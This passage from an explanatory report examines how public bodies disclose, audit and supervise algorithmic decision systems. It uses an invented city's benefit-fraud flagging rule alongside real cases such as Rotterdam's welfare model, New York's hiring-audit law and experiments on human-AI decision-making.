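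The state's lawyers replied that 15 million people were on the system and that human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis" (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). About 8.5 million of them were receiving the grant. Spending 15 minutes a month on each of the other 6.5 million would take about 10,000 full-time officials, so the state is right that it can't easily review everyone by hand. It would need far fewer people to hear only those who dispute a refusal and have new evidence. The Treasury warned that the ruling could cost up to 139 billion rand a year, but that is mostly because of a larger grant and a higher income limit, not the cost of reviewers.

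The judges pressed the government on why people who can't afford a phone must apply online for the SRD grant. They had not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. The government has extended the grant to March 2028 and put the permanent policy meant to replace it on hold until the court rules.

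## What can be published, and what publication achieves

Someone who loses a benefit can hardly dispute the decision without knowing that a program contributed to it and what data the program used. Public bodies can disclose much more than that. The table lists what the invented city could disclose about its housing benefit system, roughly from least to most revealing.

| What the city discloses | In the invented city | Who can use it most |
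|---|---|---|
| That the system exists | A program scores every application | Journalists, and claimants who thought a person had picked them out |
| Its purpose and inputs | It looks for hidden income and serious mistakes in payroll and address records | Claimants and their advisers |
| Its code and weights | 40 points for a mismatch, 20 for a move, a flag at 60 | Auditors, or anyone who can add if the rule is this simple |
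| Its training data | None, because people wrote the rule; a trained model would learn from past investigations | Auditors and researchers |
| Its results by group | The share of term-time workers it wrongly flags | The council and journalists |
| Its overrides | Caseworkers cleared 300 of 1,000 flags, with reasons | The council and auditors |
| The reasons in a single case | Why the cook scored 60 points (for her only) | The cook and the hearing officer |

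More disclosure isn't always more useful. A programmer could see from the code that the city multiplies one month's pay by twelve, but would recognise the mistake only if they knew that school cooks go unpaid in the summer. Results by group would reveal the problem only if the city kept separate figures for term-time workers, and it had no reason to do that until people started winning appeals. The cook could see the mistake as soon as she had the reasons for the decision in her own case, but she couldn't learn from them how many other people it affected.

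Few public bodies publish information about overrides, although the American kidney allocation system has a public dashboard of the patients it skips. Most published information about government algorithms falls in rows nearer the top of the table.

### Registers in the Netherlands and Britain

A register is a public list with a standard entry for each system. The Dutch register had 1,450 entries on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 eleven months earlier, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Of the 1,450, 41 described high-risk AI systems and 653 described other "impactful" algorithms, such as those that help decide on benefits.

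Nobody knows how many algorithms are missing from the register. Open State's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024), a study by a Dutch foundation that campaigns for open government, multiplied 1,600 public bodies by an estimated average of ten impactful algorithms each. The register then held 286 of the resulting 16,000, or less than 2%. On the same estimate, it now holds about 4%. The average is an informed guess, so the true share could be quite different, but the Netherlands Court of Audit's 2024 figure was also low, at 5%.

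Ministries were especially slow. At the time of Open State's study, the fifteen ministries had published 22 entries between them, and five had published none. After members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, put forward several motions about the delay, ministries promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. The finance ministry told the Tweede Kamer that its benefits office, the centre of a national scandal over childcare benefits, would not publish its algorithms until 2026.

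The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry describes Smart Check, which Amsterdam tried out in 2023 to pick welfare applications for investigation, much as the invented city does. The entry lists the data that Smart Check used and explains that one employee checked each flag, a second investigated and a third decided. It links to a privacy assessment but names the human rights assessment without linking to it. Amsterdam writes in the entry that the model chose files better than staff did and treated most groups more equally, but gives no figures. The entry marks Smart Check as "out of use" without giving a reason. Outsiders could test Amsterdam's claims only because it also released the model.

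Britain has a similar template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, introduced in 2021 and made mandatory for central government in 2024. The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous twelve months, so voluntary publication had produced very little. *Designing transparency for government AI* puts the total at 125 in spring 2026 and reports that departments met a target to publish records for every tool they had identified by March 2025. The target did not cover the separate public bodies attached to departments, or tools that departments had failed to identify.

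*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares 8,368 entries from registers around the world, including 1,507 Dutch, 133 British and 3,611 American ones. Every register names the system and the body responsible for it. Only the Dutch and American registers have a field for risks, and only the American one has a field for appeals. The American register has the most fields, but on average agencies fill in a field for only 55% of entries. Das and Guha also found 168 Dutch entries in a separate European list and could match only nine of them to the Dutch register. Different names and definitions may hide some matches, but the gap is hard to explain if both lists are nearly complete.

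Even a thin register entry may benefit the organisation that writes it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) cites research that calls registers a "meaningful box-ticking exercise", because filling them in can make an organisation more aware of its own algorithms. There is less evidence that registers help the public. In the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, British officials describe a March 2026 evaluation of whether the records increase understanding and trust. They analysed the records themselves, which can show whether an entry is readable but not whether it increased anyone's understanding or trust.

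### Canada's impact assessments

Canada released a federal register of 409 AI systems in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found in *Bureaucratic Silences* that 86% of these systems do internal work, and that the entries describe the technology far better than the training and discretion of the staff who use it.

Canada also publishes impact assessments, the questionnaires that place a system at one of four levels. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department answers 65 questions about risks, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards. If it earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, its risk score falls by 15%.

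Suppose a system scores 88 risk points, or 52% of the maximum. That puts it at Level III, where a human must make the final decision. Good enough answers about safeguards would cut the score to about 75 points, or 44%. The system would then be at Level II and could decide alone. Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so not knowing about a risk makes a system look safer.

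Departments assess themselves, so it matters that outsiders can read the answers. Departments must publish the final version and update it when the system changes. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) reports that they had published 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them concerning the immigration department. The register lists 409 systems, but the requirement covers only those that help make decisions about people or businesses, and most do internal work. A total of 22 therefore doesn't prove that departments are breaking the rules.

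### How to prove which rule the city used

A published rule is worth little if the agency quietly applies a different one. Checking would normally mean opening applicants' private files. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, explain how an agency could use a cryptographic commitment instead. This works like a sealed envelope on public display: nobody can read what is inside, and the agency can't swap it later. In the invented city, it would go like this:

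1. In January the city adds a long random number to its rule and puts both through a hash function, a public calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. It publishes the string. Changing the threshold from 60 to 65 would produce a different string, and it is practically impossible to find another rule that produces the same one. Without the random number, an outsider could try every threshold from 1 to 100 until the string matched.
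2. If the city has announced its rule, it also publishes the random number, so that anyone can confirm that the string matches the announcement. If it wants to keep the rule secret, it can show both to a court or an auditor.
3. When the cook applies, the city seals her data and her score in the same way, with new random numbers that it gives only to her. It publishes the two strings.
4. The city then publishes a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical demonstration that the January rule, applied to the sealed data, gives the sealed score. Anyone can check it without learning the data or the score.
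5. The cook uses her random numbers to confirm that the sealed data are the facts she submitted and that the sealed score is the one the city gave her.

Let f be the rule, x the cook's data, y her score, H the hash function, and q, r and s the random numbers. The city publishes H(f, q), H(x, r) and H(y, s), and proves that y = f(x) without revealing x or y. Every applicant's proof refers to the same H(f, q), so the city can't use a harsher rule for some people without failing the check.

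The proof shows only that the city followed its rule. A rule that multiplies one month's pay by twelve would pass every time, even for people whose pay varies from month to month. The proof also cannot show that the payroll records were correct or that a caseworker read the letter. Producing it is easy for a points table but can take a lot of computation for a large trained model.

### Reasons to hold something back

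Publishing a fraud rule can help people evade it. In the invented city, a payroll mismatch alone isn't enough for a flag, so someone hiding a second job won't be flagged as long as he doesn't report a change of address. Gaming works best with facts that people report themselves. Payroll records, however, come from employers, so a claimant who knows that the city checks them has a good reason to declare his wages. The city could publish its inputs and error rates but show the weights and threshold only to the council and the auditor, with a commitment to prove that it hasn't changed them. If it also checks some unflagged applications at random, even someone who knows the whole rule can't be sure of avoiding a check.

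Privacy is a bigger obstacle to releasing training data, because the data are people's files. Removing the names may not be enough, since neighbours could still recognise a school cook who moved house in March. Publishing results by group is safer unless the group is very small, but small groups are also the ones a faulty rule can harm for years without anyone noticing. For small groups, it makes more sense to let an auditor see the files under a duty of confidentiality.

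Suppliers often say that disclosure would give away trade secrets, as Northpointe did with COMPAS. But ProPublica measured that program's error rates without seeing its code. Public bodies can also refuse to buy software they aren't allowed to test. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat advises departments to check licences for terms that would restrict testing.

Even if an agency published everything, most people couldn't use it. Boehmer gives the example of residents voting on how to spend part of a city's budget. A counting method called the Method of Equal Shares protects minorities better than funding the most popular projects, but under it a project can miss out on funding because one of its own supporters voted. Reading the code wouldn't help most voters understand why.

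Boehmer would instead give people an easy way to check the result. The city could show that, if the money were divided equally among the voters, the supporters of each winning project could pay for it and the supporters of each losing project wouldn't have enough left to pay for theirs. This works because people can agree in advance on what a fair result looks like and use the votes to check whether they got one. A flag on a benefit application is harder to check this way, because whether it was right depends on facts about the applicant that the program may not have.

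### What an explanation must contain

In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on how much information individuals can request about automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

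The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't simply exclude trade secrets from the right.

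This right is tied to automated decisions under Article 22, so it may not help when a caseworker has really made up his own mind. Article 86 of the AI Act covers many of those cases by letting people ask what part a high-risk system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. Canada's directive also requires a "meaningful explanation", but the Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found it unclear what that meant.

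A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the result. The cook could be told that she would have scored 20 points instead of 60 if she had declared twelve times her monthly pay. This explanation is short, accurate and easy to understand, but it amounts to advice to declare money she never receives.

### Pamuk's alternative

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues in *Beyond transparency* that counterfactuals help people get what they want only by making them more dependent on the state. A person learns what to change to get a different decision, but not whether the demand is reasonable, and whoever chooses which counterfactual to offer gains influence over that person's life. Pamuk imagines a child protection agency telling parents that they could keep their child if they moved house or stopped drinking. The parents would have little choice but to obey, even if the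 advice made no sense to them.

She also discusses a 2025 policy under which the US State Department used AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. Within about six weeks there were reports of 1,400 cancelled visas. Students might learn from a counterfactual which phrases to delete. That would help them keep their visas, but it would also discourage them from speaking freely, and it wouldn't show whether the policy was justified.

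Publishing how the model works creates a different kind of dependence. Experts often explain a complex model by building a simpler one that imitates it, and they have to choose which features to keep. The public then needs experts to interpret the results, and those experts may work for the company that built the system. Pamuk accepts that publication is better than secrecy, but she points out that researchers still disagreed about whether Allegheny County's child welfare tool was biased, even though the county was unusually open about it. County officials never defended the choices behind the tool in a public forum that the families most affected could reach.

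She proposes a "system-level justification" instead. Officials would have to explain what the system is meant to achieve, how its designers trained it, how they weighed one kind of error against another, and who gains and loses. Citizens would judge the answers by political standards as well as legal ones, through legislatures, public hearings and protests. In the invented city, the department would have to defend investigating 600 innocent people a year to find 400 real cases.

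One of Pamuk's examples is the algorithm that set British school-leavers' grades in 2020, after the pandemic cancelled their exams. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. Pamuk argues that the public could trace the unfair results to particular choices because the government had explained its aims, which included preventing grade inflation. Protests followed, and two senior officials lost their posts. But the students also received their grades on the same day and could compare them with their friends'. Benefit claimants usually can't compare their results this way, so they depend much more on someone publishing results by group.

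Pamuk is right that the council needs this kind of justification more than it needs code. The cook still needs the reasons in her own case, because a debate about the whole system won't help her pay this month's rent. The disagreement in Allegheny also supports openness, since outside researchers could challenge the designers' account only because the county had given them access. A system-level justification still depends on experts, because someone has to calculate who gains and who loses. If the department does that itself, it will be tempted to choose the figures that make its system look best.

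## How a system can be audited while it runs

To check a system in use, an auditor needs a log that records each decision as it happens. The table shows what the invented city's log should contain for the school cook's application.

| What the log records | In the cook's case | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Rule version | The points table in force that day | Whether anyone changed the rule without approval |
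| Inputs | Declared income, one month's pay times twelve, a new address | Whether the data were wrong |
| Output | 60 points and a flag | Whether the rule gives the same score again |
| Human decision | The caseworker let the flag stand after two minutes | How often and how quickly he accepts flags |
| His reason | "Income doesn't match payroll" | Whether he considered the school's letter |
| Later outcome | The hearing officer found no hidden income | Whether the flag was right |

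Solozobov (2026) points out in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that many logs contain enough information to replay a decision but not enough to judge it. Replaying the cook's application would give 60 points every time, but to judge the decision, the auditor also needs to know that the file contained a letter.

Solozobov concedes that a log can't show whether a reviewer thought seriously about an override. Darapaneni and colleagues propose that reviewers give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and that a sample of the agreements be audited. Busy caseworkers may paste the same reason into every file, but an auditor can at least see the repetition.

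Some warning signs appear before outcomes are known. If caseworkers usually clear 30% of flags and the rate drops to 5% in a month, the applicants, the rule or the caseworkers' workload may have changed. The drop is a reason to review files, but it doesn't prove a fault.

### Investigating cases the city would have paid

The last row of the log stays empty for most applications because of the problem of selective outcomes. To fill it in, the city has to investigate some cleared and some unflagged applications that it would otherwise pay. It should choose them at random, because if supervisors picked the clearances that looked suspicious, they would find more mistakes than usual and couldn't work out the overall error rate.

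Suppose the city investigates 60 of the 300 cleared applications each year. If the caseworkers are as careful as in the earlier example, 12 of the 60 will need investigation and 48 will not. At the council's ratio of 2 to 1, this check does 24 units of net harm a year, a fifth of the 120 units that careful review gains. The city can reduce the harm by continuing to pay people while it checks, and by asking for documents before visiting their homes.

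Learning about unflagged applications takes more checks, since only 200 of the 9,000 need investigation. A random sample of 450 would include about ten of them, and the city could then conclude only that it misses between 100 and 360 cases a year. To produce that estimate, it would have checked about 440 people who had done nothing wrong.

### Planted cases

The city can also test its caseworkers with files whose right answer it already knows. Airport security does this with software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. The city could take old applications that investigators have fully resolved, change the names, and mix them in with the real flags. Once the caseworker decides, the software removes the planted file, so the decision doesn't affect anyone's payment.

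*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists, which can confirm that a reviewer has had training and knows about automation bias, with tests that measure whether the reviewer notices bad outputs and overrides them correctly.

The careful caseworkers in the earlier example clear 240 of the 600 wrong flags, or 40%, and 60 of the 400 correct ones, or 15%. Caseworkers who clear 300 flags at random clear about 30% of each kind. With 100 planted files of each kind, the city could easily tell these two groups apart. It couldn't judge one caseworker from only five files of each kind, because luck might produce either pattern.

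*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI's judgement in science, plants one known error in a verified answer and compares the results with and without an explicit instruction to audit. The same comparison is useful for the city's caseworkers. If they catch planted errors only when their manager has told them to expect some, they have the skill but don't normally use it, perhaps because they have too many files.

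Planted cases contain only mistakes somebody has thought of. Before the cook's appeal, nobody in the city would have planted a case about unpaid summers. Planted cases therefore can't replace the random sample, which can turn up problems nobody expected.

### A test that can run after every case

Suppose the auditor gets the results for cleared files one at a time and wants to know as soon as possible whether the caseworkers are doing harm. An ordinary statistical test limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, but only if the auditor decides in advance how many files to check and tests once. An auditor who tests ten times as the results come in, and stops at the first alarming one, has about a 19% chance of a false alarm. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who keeps testing indefinitely is certain to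 get a false alarm eventually.

Testing by betting solves this problem. Imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets that more than a third of the cleared files needed investigation. At the council's ratio, one third is the point above which clearing flags does more harm than good. After each file, her wealth changes like this:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + L(x − 1/3))

Here x is 1 if the file needed investigation and 0 if it didn't. L is the size of her stake, which she has to choose before she sees the result. If L is 1, a file that needed investigation multiplies her money by 5/3, and one that didn't multiplies it by 2/3. The auditor raises an alarm if she ever reaches $20. Six bad clearances in a row would trigger it by turning her $1 into about $21.

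If exactly a third of the cleared files needed investigation, the bet is fair:

(1/3 × 5/3) + (2/3 × 2/3) = 1

On average she neither gains nor loses, however long she plays. Suppose thousands of sceptics make this fair bet, and each stops on reaching $20. If more than one in twenty reached $20, their money alone would bring the average above $1, which is impossible in a fair game. So the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the auditor checks for one after every file indefinitely. If fewer than a third of the files needed investigation, the bet is worse than fair for her and a false alarm is even less likely. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces this result to the mathematician Jean Ville, in 1939. The formula for her wealth comes from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020), with the city's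 one-third limit put in.

How soon the alarm comes depends on how bad the clearances are. Suppose 60% of the cleared files needed investigation. Her wealth grows by multiplication, so it is easiest to add up logarithms. With L at 1, the average gain per file is

0.6 × ln(5/3) + 0.4 × ln(2/3) ≈ 0.144

She needs ln(20), which is about 3.0, so the alarm comes after about 21 files. If only 40% needed investigation, the best stake is 0.3 and the alarm takes about 310 files. The city clears fewer files than that in a year, so the alarm would take more than a year even if an auditor checked every clearance.

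By checking 60 files a year, the auditor would catch the first problem in about four months and the second in about five years. The second does less harm per file but lasts much longer. Before the auditor caught each problem, unchecked clearances would have done the city about 67 units of harm in the first case and 248 in the second. An auditor who expects small, lasting problems therefore needs a bigger sample.

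The sceptic doesn't know in advance which stake to choose. If she uses a stake of 1 when 40% of the files needed investigation, her wealth will usually shrink over time and she will probably never raise the alarm. She can put half her dollar on each stake, and the two alarms then come after about 25 and 380 files. She can also adjust the stake as she learns from earlier files, which is the method used in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023).

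A long good period delays the detection of later errors. If the caseworkers do well for 100 files, a sceptic who always stakes 1 will have almost nothing left. If 60% of clearances then start to be wrong, she would need about 175 more files to reach $20. The city can give her a new dollar each year, or whenever the rule changes, but each new dollar adds another 5% chance of a false alarm.

A second bettor can bet instead that fewer than a third of cleared files needed investigation. With a stake of 0.6, this bettor reaches $20 after about 70 files if the true share is 20%. The council would then have good evidence that the caseworkers' overrides help, which it can't get from the lack of an alarm alone.

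The method can also compare groups. Chugg and colleagues pair one person from each group and bet on the difference in how the system treats them. They tested it on credit, census and insurance data, including cases where the model was retrained partway through. In the city, an auditor could bet that the rule flags innocent term-time workers more often than other innocent applicants.

Zhou and colleagues offer a method for auditors who don't know which group to worry about. The auditor can switch from one suspected group to another during the test and keep the evidence already gathered, as long as each file is drawn at random from the chosen group. In their experiments, this sometimes led to a firm conclusion after only 20 cases. But they warn that passing such an audit shows little if the auditor was bad at looking for problems. The files also can't be used to estimate the system's average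 error rate, because the auditor chose groups where problems seemed likely.

### What an alarm should set off

If nobody has to act on an alarm, the department can ignore it. The city should decide the consequences before the test begins and make them more severe as the evidence grows. When the sceptic reaches $20, the auditor could notify the department and the council, and the department would have to double the sample. At $100, which she has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching by luck, caseworkers could need a second signature to clear a flag. If 60% of the clearances were wrong, she would get from $20 to $100 in about 11 more files, so waiting for the stronger evidence would add little delay.

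The city should decide what to suspend based on which test raised the alarm. If there are too many bad clearances, the problem is with the review. The city should keep the algorithm running, because at the council's ratio it still does more good than harm without the review. It should also keep appeals, since the cook needed her appeal. If the alarm shows that the rule wrongly flags term-time workers, the department should suspend the faulty calculation and refer the rule to the council.

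The council also has to approve the test's limit. At a ratio of 1 to 1, the limit would be one half instead of one third, and caseworkers who had failed the test could then pass it.

After a software update, good results under the old version are weak evidence about the new one. Caputo proposes that American agencies keep a dossier on each AI system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. An auditor could use the dossier to see when to start a new test.

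### Who should do the auditing

The people who know a system best often have the most to lose from a bad result.

| Auditor | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| The agency itself | Every file, every day | Weak, since it chose the system and has to defend it |
| A public auditor, such as a state comptroller | Usually a legal power to demand records, but only occasional visits | Strong, if the agency can't dismiss it or cut its budget |
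| Outsiders, such as journalists and academics | Whatever the agency agrees or is forced to release | Strong, but they depend on the agency for data |

The city could divide the work. The department would keep the log and investigate the sampled files, because it has the staff and the legal power. The public auditor would draw the sample, so that the department couldn't choose easy files, and would also write the planted cases and calculate the sceptic's wealth. Outsiders would get enough anonymous data to repeat the calculation.

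### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to hire an independent auditor each year to check the tools for bias. Employers must post the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators treat anything below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

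For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after New York City's law on automated hiring tools took effect. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. They could not conclude that the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law applies only if a tool's output counts for more than any other factor or is used to overrule a human's conclusion, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit.

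Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result had good reason not to publish it, since a rejected applicant could use it in a lawsuit.

The law also leaves much for auditors to decide. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law doesn't specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process. An audit of the tool alone would miss recruiters whose overrides mostly favour men.

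The state comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible city agency had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. Because enforcement depended on complaints, the staff also made test calls to the city's hotline. Three quarters of the calls never reached the agency.

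The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has since gained money and staff and become more aggressive in general. This is encouraging, but it does not show whether enforcement of the hiring law has improved. The comptroller's review is better evidence for the value of public auditors, because it found problems that the agency had missed in the same documents.

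### The audit of Rotterdam's welfare model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank about 30,000 people on welfare by their risk of breaking the rules. The city investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the model. It sent requests to governments across Europe, and only Rotterdam handed over a trained model. The city refused to release the training data on privacy grounds, then accidentally sent some of it in the code of a web page of charts.

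The journalists made two copies of the data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and ran both through the model. Any difference in the scores had to come from gender. They repeated this for other characteristics and found that the model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people and people who spoke poor Dutch, among others.

In the city's own evaluation, the model had been only 50% better than picking people at random. In the invented city, a random 1,000 applications contain about 60 that need investigation, so a model 50% better than random would find about 90, compared with 400 for the points table.

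Rotterdam had also written a program to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but confirmed that it never used it. The Rotterdam Court of Audit, a public auditor, had warned that the language variables could lead to discrimination. The city says it suspended the model after similar internal checks found bias that it couldn't remove. The agency, which had the best access, was slow to check the model, and outsiders who wanted to examine it had to wait for years.

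Even then, the journalists couldn't find out how often the model was wrong about each group, because the city withheld those outcomes. They could show that women got higher scores than otherwise identical men, but not whether women had broken the rules more often. The training data also covered only people the city had already investigated. A random sample of everyone on welfare would have helped with both problems, and only the city could have collected it.

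### Utah's prescription pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that relaxes human checks in stages. Nolla Health's AI system can issue new prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews the decision afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

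The early stages protect patients, but they can't reveal rare mistakes. If the physician found nothing wrong in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 without a mistake, it could be as high as 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne cream, where most errors mean a rash or a wasted month, but not for a drug that can kill.

These figures also assume that the physicians notice every mistake. Someone who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions in a row may read the next one less carefully, so the state could plant a few wrong ones to test whether physicians catch them. It could also base each decision to relax oversight on the results as well as the number of patients, and require approval in advance again if the weekly samples showed a problem.

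## Controlled experiments on human supervision and public acceptance

An experimenter usually knows the right answer to every case, which a benefits office almost never does, and can therefore compare people, a program and the two together on the same cases. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 106 such experiments. Of the 5,126 papers it started with, it kept the 74 that reported how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. The papers date from January 2020 to June 2023, and most of the programs classified or predicted things rather than writing text.

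### Better than whom?

The experiments produced 370 results on many different scales, so the researchers converted them all to Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.23 means the better of the two working alone would beat the average combined score about 59% of the time.

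The relevant figure depends on what the city is deciding. If the law requires a caseworker to make the decision, the city should ask whether a program would help her, and it probably would. If the city already has a program and is considering adding a reviewer, it should compare the program and reviewer together with the program alone.

The losses came from decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed list of options, as a caseworker does when she clears a flag or lets it stand. These tasks made up about 85% of the results and averaged −0.27. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, averaged +0.19, but there were only 34 such results, so that average could be due to chance.

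The pattern reversed when people alone did better than the AI alone. The combination then beat both, outperforming people alone by 0.46. When the AI alone did better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One experiment used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

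In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the program. This is plausible, though the meta-analysis can't prove it. So before the city decides how much freedom to give its caseworkers, it should find out whether they or the program are better at judging flags. It could use planted files to test this.

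Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average. Results varied so much between experiments that the average poorly predicts the effect in any particular office.

### Tests with newer models

Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for, read and analysed experiments involving generative AI, and they will keep adding new ones. They had included 420 papers by 26 October 2026. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The loss estimate rests on only 171 results, compared with 1,955 for the gain, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself.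 The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

A program could instead choose between a person's answer and the AI's. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and more than 420 people. The tasks included reading long documents, checking facts and spotting deception. The model answered 68.9% of questions correctly, while the people's majority answer was correct on 49.9%. Choosing between the two by confidence raised the score to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence was of little help in identifying them.

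Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, picked tasks that left more room for improvement. Groups of three people got 62.5% right, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got 65.3%. Since the groups were right on many of the questions Sonnet got wrong, someone who always knew whether to believe the group or Sonnet would have scored 78%.

When people saw Sonnet's three most likely answers, with reasons, before choosing their own, their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't prove that the help caused the drop. If it did, the help removed over two fifths of the corrections that make a human check worthwhile, and an office that tracked only overall accuracy would barely have noticed.

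Replacing the human check with a second AI may not solve this. Sonnet's mistakes overlapped more with those of Google's Gemini than with people's, so a person could catch errors that both models make.

Conversation may work better than one-way advice. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data on 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while talking to one of two AI models. People working alone got 55.5% right, while GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, got 71%. Talking to GPT-4o raised people's scores by an estimated 24 points, to above the model's own, and they improved even on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone.

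The same researchers analysed an older experiment in which 1,621 people received AI answers and explanations but couldn't reply. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The two experiments used different tasks and different AI, so conversation may not explain the whole difference in results. Still, the invented city's caseworkers are like the people in the older experiment, because they see a score from the points table and two reasons but can't ask follow-up questions.

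Riedl and Weidmann also found that the people who did best alone were not always the ones who did best with AI. An office choosing reviewers should therefore test them with the program they will be reviewing.

### Do people learn when to trust a program?

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (March 2019), Green and Chen tested several ways of showing people a risk score. They asked 1,156 online workers to read short profiles of defendants and estimate the chance that each would miss trial or be arrested again. Another 732 workers estimated the chance that borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 cases taken from real records.

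Some participants saw no score, while others saw one, sometimes with an explanation, sometimes already filled in as their answer, and sometimes only after they had made their own estimate. Showing the score usually improved their estimates, but the average participant still did worse than the algorithm. Participants couldn't tell how accurate their own estimates or the algorithm's were, and they didn't rely on the algorithm more when it was more accurate. They also responded to the algorithm differently for black and white defendants.

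Asking people for their own estimate first worked best across the two tasks. The city could do the same by hiding the points until a caseworker has recorded her view. She would still know that the program had flagged the file, unless the city mixed in some unflagged files.

One group learned the actual outcome after each case but did no better than people who had never seen the algorithm's score. This seems to count against the view of Berger and colleagues, who think that experiments make people look worse than they are by giving them no chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that a typical participant judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without ever learning the right answers. Only ten of the papers included a group that learned the answers.

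In groups with feedback, people working with AI scored 0.12 above the better of the two alone, compared with 0.17 below it in groups without feedback. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, with scores 0.30 above with feedback and 0.31 below without. But none of the experiments in the 74 papers assigned feedback at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

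Bail decisions may be hard to learn from. A defendant with a 30% risk will usually turn up in court and stay out of trouble, so one outcome is weak evidence of whether 30% was a good estimate. A benefit investigation provides clearer feedback, because the applicant either hid income or didn't. If the city investigates a random sample of cleared files for its audit, it should also tell the caseworkers what it finds.

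### Combining answers by formula

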